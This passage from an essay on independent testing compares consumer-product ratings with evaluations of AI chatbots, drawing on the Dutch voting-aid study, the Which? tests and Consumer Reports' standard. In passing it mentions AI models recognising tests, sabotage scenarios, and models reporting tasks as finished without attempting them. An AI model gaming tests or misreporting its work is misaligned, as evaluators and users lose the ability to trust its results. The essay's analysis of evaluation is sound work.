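AP's measure is easier to defend than CAISI's count of Chinese Communist Party narratives, because a profile built to match one party has a right answer that doesn't depend on the tester's politics. Its weakness is that real voters agree with different parties on different issues, such as housing and immigration, and many would type a sentence or two instead of a full set of views. The study is good evidence that the chatbots could not do a voting aid's job, but weaker evidence of how many voters they misled.

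AP put the faults down to the way chatbots work, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. It did not accuse the companies of deliberate bias. AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, nevertheless urged voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, because how they work is "neither transparent nor verifiable", and called on the companies to prevent such use. The warning came eight days before the vote, which left little time to correct a mistake in the study, but a warning after the election would have been too late to help voters.

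### What followed the warning

Heerma, the interior minister, told parliament in March 2026 that he had talked to providers of language models, partly because of AP's findings, but he did not mention any change they had agreed to make. In his written answers, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), he also conceded that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. The government had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral in elections, and Heerma was considering whether it should continue to do so.

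By then other people had built voting aids on top of the same models. Local media reported that one recommended parties that were not standing in the election. The minister mentioned another, keus.nl, which ran on Anthropic's Claude until its creator took it offline. A test of four chatbots can't cover such sites, which may have faults of their own as well as those of the underlying model.

AP issued a second warning on 12 March 2026, before municipal elections, according to NL Times' *voting aid*. This time it tested five chatbots, including Claude, and less than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*. Adding Claude was sensible because, after the first study, Anthropic could have said that the warning did not apply to its product, much as sellers of battery additives had said about the National Bureau of Standards' 1931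 circular.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) similarly reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom fictitious voters should support. Its researchers work at a university centre rather than a consumer organisation, but their findings make it less likely that AP's result came from something specific to Dutch parties or AP's profiles.

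### Forty questions from Which?

In September 2025 the British consumer association Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The testers used a clean browser with a British internet address on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could reset to the same starting point between runs. Experts from Which?, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility included whether an answer carried prominent warnings, such as advice to see a doctor. Which? published the overall scores that November.

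| Tool | Answers marked | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40 | 71% |
| Google's AI Overviews | 28 | 70% |
| Gemini | 40 | 69% |
| Copilot | 40 | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 40 | 64% |
| Meta AI | 40 | 55% |

ChatGPT was the tool people used most, according to a survey of 4,189 adults that Which? commissioned, and it came second to last.

Many of the mistakes were ordinary ones that could cost someone money. When asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out that the limit for these tax-free savings accounts is £20,000, and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Copilot also wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. Gemini advised withholding money from a bad builder, which could put the customer in breach of contract.

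The ranking is less reliable than these examples. If marks for single answers typically differed from a tool's average by 20 points, then with 40 answers per tool, the difference between two tools' averages would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The error would be somewhat smaller because the tools all answered the same questions. The top four tools are within three points of each other, so their order means little. Meta AI trails the leader by 16 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

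AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? adjusted the score in proportion and called it comparable with the other tools' scores. That comparison is doubtful, because Google may leave out the summary when a question is difficult. If Gemini had averaged 60% (an invented figure) on the 12 questions without a summary, its overall score would imply an average of about 73% on the other 28, higher than that of AI Overviews. Which? could have settled this by publishing every tool's average on the same 28 questions.

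The press release also omits the weights of the five criteria. Perplexity scored highest on the first four but apparently not on ethical responsibility, so a large weight on that criterion, which covers warnings, could have changed the winner. A company can also easily add warnings without improving its advice.

Google said that Gemini reminds users to double-check its answers and recommends professional advice on sensitive topics. Microsoft said that Copilot links to its sources and encouraged people to verify its answers. OpenAI recommended switching on ChatGPT's search tool and called GPT-5, its latest default model, its most accurate yet. GPT-5 came out in August, so Which? had probably already tested it, but the press release doesn't give model versions or search settings. Meta did not comment and Perplexity did not respond. None of the companies that commented disputed a particular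 answer or mark.

### Criteria before ratings

Consumer Reports began with criteria, publishing its *Consumer Finance AI Standard* in 2026. The standard sets out nine principles for AI in financial products, all based on whether the product is working for the consumer. Each principle has criteria, indicators and evaluation procedures. The standard builds on the Digital Standard of 2018, a set of criteria for connected products such as televisions and phones. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of the work.

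Delicia Hand, who leads this work at Consumer Reports, explains in *Test AI, Against What?* why criteria must come before testing. Engineers cannot rate a child's car seat until someone has defined what the seat must do in a crash at 35 mph. Hand writes that if they tested every financial AI product on the market without criteria, they "would come back with anecdotes".

The results from Which? support this argument. ChatGPT and Perplexity both answered a question about tax refunds with links to the free government service and to companies that charge high fees for the same thing. Every link may have been accurate, so a tester who marked only accuracy might have found nothing wrong. Under the standard's "duty of vigor", a product should act on its user's behalf when it detects that the user's rights are at stake. Hand's main example is a woman whose bank's app refuses her a car loan because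 of her "credit profile". The app does not tell her that the law entitles her to a more specific reason, or that she can dispute wrong information and ask for a person to review the decision. She gives up and looks elsewhere for a loan, on worse terms.

Banks check their own models, but mostly for other purposes. Hand cites guidance that American banking regulators issued in April 2026, which defines model risk in terms of harm to the bank and excludes generative AI. A consumer tester could cover what these checks leave out.

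Criteria written before testing can still take a side in a policy dispute. Consumer Reports' *Principle 8* calls for fairness tests based on outcomes, such as whether some groups get fewer loans, regardless of what federal law requires. In April 2026 the federal consumer finance agency decided that the main law against discrimination in lending does not make lenders liable on the basis of outcomes, and Consumer Reports opposed the decision. Under its statutes, Stiftung Warentest leaves such campaigning to others. Consumer Reports at least publishes the criterion, so readers who disagree with it can ignore that part of the result.

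The published procedures also let laboratories repeat the tests and banks run them on their own products before release. Some banks will design their products to pass the tests, but that may do little harm here, because a bank that adds a notice about the right to a human review just to meet the standard still informs its customers of that right.

### What an ordinary account can show

Hand describes testers using an app as ordinary customers would. They download it, open an account, deposit money, transfer small amounts and read the app's messages when something goes wrong. Nobody at the company knows which account is theirs. A dealer who had unknowingly sold Consumer Reports a car later told its staff that he would have treated the shopper differently if he had known who the car was for.

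Using an ordinary account also reduces the risk, raised by Hand, that the software will recognise a test. The account looks like any other, and the company cannot supply a special version. But the questions can still reveal the test, as the British institute's sabotage scenarios did. For example, questions from hundreds of neatly typical Dutch voters give a chatbot a clue that it would not get from real voters.

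Some of the criteria are difficult or impossible to check as a customer. Under Principle 8, companies should keep records that a non-technical examiner could follow, but customers cannot see those records. Fairness between groups is hard to test because it requires many applications. If a lender approved 60% of one group and 50% of another, the testers would need nearly 400 comparable applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For these criteria, Consumer Reports would need data from the company or a regulator.

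A clean account also differs from one used for a year, because chatbots can draw on earlier conversations. Which? reset the browser, which removes that influence and makes the comparison fair, but also makes the test less like normal use. In a separate test of five chatbots on money questions, Which? partly addressed this by having its testers play a customer. When a chatbot asked for details before estimating a mortgage, they said that the user was employed, earned £35,000 and had saved £10,000 for a deposit. Every chatbot that asked therefore got the same facts, and the testers could see which ones asked.

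### Varying answers and changing products

Unlike a washing machine, which does much the same thing each time, a chatbot can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Which? marked 228 answers, which comes to one per question for each tool. If a tool gets a certain question wrong 30% of the time, a single try will miss the fault 70% of the time, while five tries have about an 83% chance of revealing it at least once. The ISA mistake shows that ChatGPT can give that bad advice, but not how often it does. The overall scores are less affected, because lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel out over 40 questions.

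Asking each question five times would have given the experts more than 1,100 answers to mark, which is a lot of work for helpline staff. Repeating only ten of the questions would take less work and be enough to estimate how much the answers vary. AP's study had less of this problem because it used many profiles for each party.

The products also change after publication. Which? took about two months to publish its scores, and OpenAI has released several models since then, including GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute tested. ChatGPT's 64% score applies to a product that has largely been replaced under the same name. Testers should record the exact date, the settings and, if the company discloses it, the model version.

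Repeating the test could remedy this, but the follow-ups so far are poor measures of change. AP's second study covered a different kind of election and added a chatbot. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was a more direct attempt by public broadcasters, who followed up an earlier BBC study partly to learn whether the tools had improved. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries checked answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that the tools still routinely misrepresented it. Expanding the study to 14 languages showed that the problem was widespread, but only the part that matched the original BBC test could show a change.

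Which? is well placed to repeat its test because its press release quotes or describes only about ten of the 40 questions. Google said it uses examples of mistakes to improve AI Overviews, so the published questions may get better answers next time even if the product has not improved in general. If Which? asked all 40 again and scores rose much more on the published questions than on the others, it would have good evidence that the companies had mostly fixed the published examples rather than improved their products in general.

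## What the cases share and where AI models differ from products

The table compares how each body paid for and ran its tests, and how makers responded.

| Case | Funder | Who set the protocol | Samples | Prior notice | Named results | Makers' response | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-X2 battery additive | Government | Bureau, adapting the seller's procedure | Old batteries the seller approved | For the 1952 test, not the circular | Rarely | Lobbied senators | No protection from its own department |
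| Consumers Union | Readers | Itself | Bought in shops | None | Yes | Sued | Changed one test midway, ran another at the wrong speed |
| Stiftung Warentest | Sales, investments, licences; state grant until 2023 | Itself, with expert advice | Bought anonymously | Method and data | Yes | Sued; some allegedly changed recipes | Verdicts resting on one measurement |
| Cigarettes | Government, later mostly industry | Government chemist | Bought in 50 places | Published method | Yes | Designed for the test | Puffs unlike smokers' |
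| Diesel cars | Mostly manufacturers | Regulators | Supplied by makers | Published method | Yes | Defeat device | Cars could recognise the test |
| Crash ratings | Government, insurers or mixed | Each programme | Dealers, some factory lists | Published method | Yes | Stronger cars | Untested side left weak |
| Face recognition | Government | NIST | Submitted by developers | Rules, not photographs | Yes | Better accuracy, selective advertising | Finished products untested |
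| CAISI | Government | CAISI | Downloads and cloud access | Unclear | Chinese models yes, American ones sometimes | Little in public | Reports on one country's models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Itself | Lent by developers | Findings, not full method | Usually | Fixed safeguards | Unpublished access terms |
| Public chatbots | Members or government | Each tester | Ordinary public access | Which? sought comments | Mostly | Pointed to disclaimers | Few repeated questions |

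These cases suggest that makers improve what testers measure and neglect the rest. They also suggest that a tester's independence depends more on funding and appointments than on technical skill, and that correct results can still damage the tester. Each pattern has exceptions.

### When published ratings change behaviour

A rating gives a maker a reason to improve only if somebody acts on it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on published ratings, mostly in health care, education and finance. Buyers responded mainly when a rating was easy to understand and gave them new information. When General Motors gave its employees health plan ratings, for example, they responded to the overall scores but not to the specific measures.

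Even so, published ratings may change few people's choices. In one study of American federal retirees, health plan ratings led only 0.7% to choose a different plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each of those people, but $1.11 when averaged over all the retirees in the study.

Sellers may respond to quality scores more than buyers do. *Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (Vatter, 2025) models the market for Medicare Advantage, the private health plans available to older Americans. In the model, more than half the benefit of a better scoring system would come from insurers improving their plans, and the rest from helping people choose. Because insurers aim for the scoring threshold, a single pass mark would achieve 98% of the benefit. This suggests that Euro NCAP's choice of minimum scores matters more than how many stars it awards.

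The evidence that sellers improve is mixed. After a federal law required larger water suppliers to mail reports to their customers, violations by the Massachusetts suppliers it covered fell by 30 to 44%, according to Dranove and Jin's review. But the best-known success, restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County, has become doubtful. The county began requiring restaurants to display their grades in 1998, and the share with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. Jin and Phillip Leslie had found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

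Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, and that admissions were already falling by then. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect". Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, defended their conclusion but conceded most of the objection by accepting that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. Neither side disputed that inspection scores rose, so the grades may have resembled tar readings, which improved without a clear gain in health.

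Makers therefore usually raise the score, and they do so by improving the product if that is the easiest way. A carmaker can hardly get a good crash rating without building a stronger car, but a cigarette maker could improve its score just by putting holes in the filter. Dranove and Jin found no consensus on whether the benefits of published ratings outweigh the costs. Winston (2008), in *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, was harsher, calling government information policies "weak solutions in search of a problem".

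### Effort and the unmeasured task

Economists have a standard explanation for why a good score can come at the expense of something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results, and who may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing. In the model, effort on one task competes with effort on the others, so a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. The harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the measured one, and a fixed wage may be best.

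Suppose an AI developer has 100 engineers. It assigns *m* of them to making its model refuse harmful requests, which an institute measures, and *u* to making it answer harmless requests that sound alarming, which nobody measures. The quality of each behaviour is the square root of the number of engineers working on it (all these figures are invented). If the developer values both behaviours equally, it maximises √*m* + √*u* by assigning 50 engineers to each. Each quality is then about 7.1, for a total of about 14.1.

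Now a published rating makes the measured quality three times as valuable to the developer. The developer therefore maximises 3√*m* + √*u*, moving engineers until one more engineer would add the same value to either task. That happens when 3/(2√*m*) = 1/(2√*u*), or *m* = 9*u*, which puts 90 engineers on refusals and 10 on harmless requests. The published score rises by 34% to 9.5, but the other quality falls to 3.2 and the total to 12.6. With the same split, the developer would need 125 engineers to bring the total back to 14.1.

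American nursing homes behaved much like this developer after the government began publishing some measures of their quality. In a study that Dranove and Jin describe, the published measures did not improve significantly, the unpublished ones got worse, and there was no sign that the homes put in more resources. Cars are a partial counterexample. The RAV4's passenger side lagged behind its driver's side in the small-overlap test, but there is no evidence that the passenger side got worse. Some engineering also improves measured and unmeasured safety together, which removes the conflict in the example.

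Sellers can also raise a score by avoiding difficult cases. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals had a reason to turn away the sickest patients, and one study found worse outcomes for those patients. A chatbot that declines hard questions could improve its average in the same way, which is one reason to doubt the score that Which? gave Google's AI Overviews.

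The obvious remedy is to measure the neglected task too. If the institute in the example also published how often the model refused harmless requests, and buyers cared equally about both figures, the developer would go back to 50 engineers on each. Another is to change the weights. According to *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), the most accurate score underweights some features, to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others. A public body might struggle to explain why an important quality counted for so little. Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* that Euro NCAP plans instead to test a wider range of situations, so that carmakers cannot engineer for a few known targets.

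### Money, appointments and skill

The director nearly lost his job even though the battery tests were technically excellent. CAISI lost a new director after four days and then had to stop publishing for a time. Stiftung Warentest's supervisory board gives its executives better protection. Commercial testers face a different pressure, because makers can take their business elsewhere. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that garages testing car emissions gave favourable results to win future customers. When Fitch, a third large agency, gained market share in rating corporate bonds, the ratings became more favourable to the companies issuing them and less informative. More testers may therefore not help if the makers choose among them.

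Euro NCAP's star ratings match real injuries fairly well, even though manufacturers pay for many of its tests. Its rules for choosing cars and laboratories probably matter more than who pays. Consumers Union took no money from manufacturers but still tested car seats at the wrong speed.

A tester without its own experts can also become dependent on the companies it checks, and risks approving whatever they tell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American aviation regulator delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management. Secure funding and appointments allow a tester to publish unwelcome results, but it also needs expertise to get those results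 right.

### Correct results that hurt the tester

The evidence for the last pattern is thin. The National Bureau of Standards was right about AD-X2 and eventually gave up most testing of commercial products, though it kept the support of scientists. Consumers Union spent heavily to defend its Samurai test, but the result is still disputed. Euro NCAP, by contrast, seems only to have gained from its verdict on the Rover 100.

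The bureau's superiors could punish it, and it had to persuade people with statistics while satisfied customers told senators that the powder worked. Statistics are much easier to dispute than a photograph of a crushed car. State AI institutes have both weaknesses, since they belong to governments and many of their findings are percentages about products that people like.

### Where models differ from products

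*Models change after the test.* Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Manufacturers also change detergents and cars, and Euro NCAP already records a car's software version. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. This is difficult because outsiders may not notice when a company changes a model on its own servers. A downloaded model stays the same until someone modifies it, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) points out that even small modifications can override the model's safety features.

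*The same prompt gives different answers.* Conventional software tests check that a given input produces a known output. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) argues that this does not suit AI, because its output varies and there is often no single right answer. Crash testers usually wreck only one car of each model in each type of test, although *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) claims that nobody would accept a car safety rating based on a single run. They can rely on one car because cars from the same production line are nearly identical, whereas a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary.

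Testers can respond by asking more questions and claiming less. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety tests are informative if testers work out beforehand what a given number of trials could establish. Early drug regulators failed to do this when they took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a harmful answer. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million, and even that rate would produce 1,000 harmful answers per billion. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of real ones, but attackers choose questions to provoke harmful answers.

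The instructions and tools that a product adds to a model alter the model's behaviour. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a product may inherit its model's risks, but that a good safety result for the model does not automatically apply to the product. Testing an engine on a stand raises the same problem, which is why the finished car is tested as well. Which? likewise tested chatbots as finished products. But one model may run inside thousands of products, too many for any tester to cover. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* warns that automated tests under CAISI's draft guidelines could miss the effects of instructions and tools if testers reach models only through developers' programming interfaces.

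*People disagree about good behaviour.* Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the goals of "general purpose" AI are contested and badly defined. Buyers disagree about washing machines too, and publishing separate scores helps in both cases. Few people would dispute that some behaviour is bad, such as reporting a task as finished without attempting it. For political questions, a tester can report how often a model takes each side without calling either answer better, though the choice of questions can still favour one side. A consumer association can openly take a position, but a state institute that grades political answers works for a government with its own political views.

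*Some findings help attackers.* Companies already hire specialists to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses to them in detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with full reports for company boards and sometimes regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. The Ada Lovelace Institute also favours keeping some tests confidential, to stop developers from training on them. But outsiders cannot check a result whose evidence is secret. Delaying publication can give a developer time to fix a model it runs itself, but the developer cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

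*A few developers control early access.* CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Losing one developer's cooperation would leave a large gap. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use confidential information.

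Most product testers, however, never had early access. An institute could likewise test the public version of a model and publish the results even if the developer refused to cooperate. The results would come too late if the model was dangerous from the day of its release. European product law deals with this risk more firmly by requiring an accredited outside body to examine some high-risk products before they go on sale, which the manufacturer cannot refuse.

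*States compete through their companies.* Abdu and Jacobs describe AI evaluations as a proxy battlefield for geopolitics and marketing. They quote the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the ARC-AGI tests and calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". Car testing shows that national rivalry need not decide the results. In September 2026 Euro NCAP gave five stars to three Chinese cars, while the European CUPRA Raval needed an optional pack to get its fifth star. But Euro NCAP is not a government agency, and few people treat a small car's rating as a measure of national power. CAISI has published some results that favoured Chinese models, but its choice of models remains one-sided.

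### Doubts about the comparison

In May 2026 the American non-profit Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which models its approach on car crash-test ratings and seeks some of its funding from big technology companies, according to Euronews. Its founders hope for a "race to the top" among developers, though KVIA cautioned that ranking the safety of AI would probably be far harder than judging a crash. The institute had not yet explained what a crash test for a chatbot would be, according to a Euronews passage quoted by Gruber (2026).

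Abdu and Jacobs have a deeper objection to the comparison with technical standards. In other fields, experts and affected groups agree on a standard before products are evaluated against it, whereas in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of the standard. A company that writes its own safety test can then appear to have the authority of a standards body, although nobody outside the company agreed to the test. The comparison can also be used to argue for delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than testing for cars and aeroplanes, and called for more funding for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs think this puts technical expertise, especially the industry's, at the centre of decisions that are partly political.

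This is a strong argument against letting companies certify themselves, but a weaker one against comparative tests, which have often come before an agreed standard. Consumers Union tested how cars swerved long before the government had a driven rollover test. Dranove and Jin add that Congress required disclosure of rollover risks in 2000, which encouraged the creation of minimum standards in 2005. Comparative testers earned their authority mainly by being independent and explaining their methods. Abdu and Jacobs are still right that somebody should ask the people affected what a test ought to measure, particularly when a government runs it.

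Weidinger and colleagues argue for learning from older industries because those industries kept revising what they measured. Car safety first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on seat belts and car design, and later included pedestrians. Reports of harm after a product's release can also improve later tests. AI evaluation had much to revise too, since fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI by the end of 2023 took account of how people interact with it. Several of these researchers work for AI developers, but the tests they want would be harder for their employers to pass.

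Microsoft, also a developer, consulted experts from eight other fields and concluded that no analogy fits AI perfectly. *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports the experts' warning that early design choices are hard to undo. The puff size in the FTC's cigarette test is an example.
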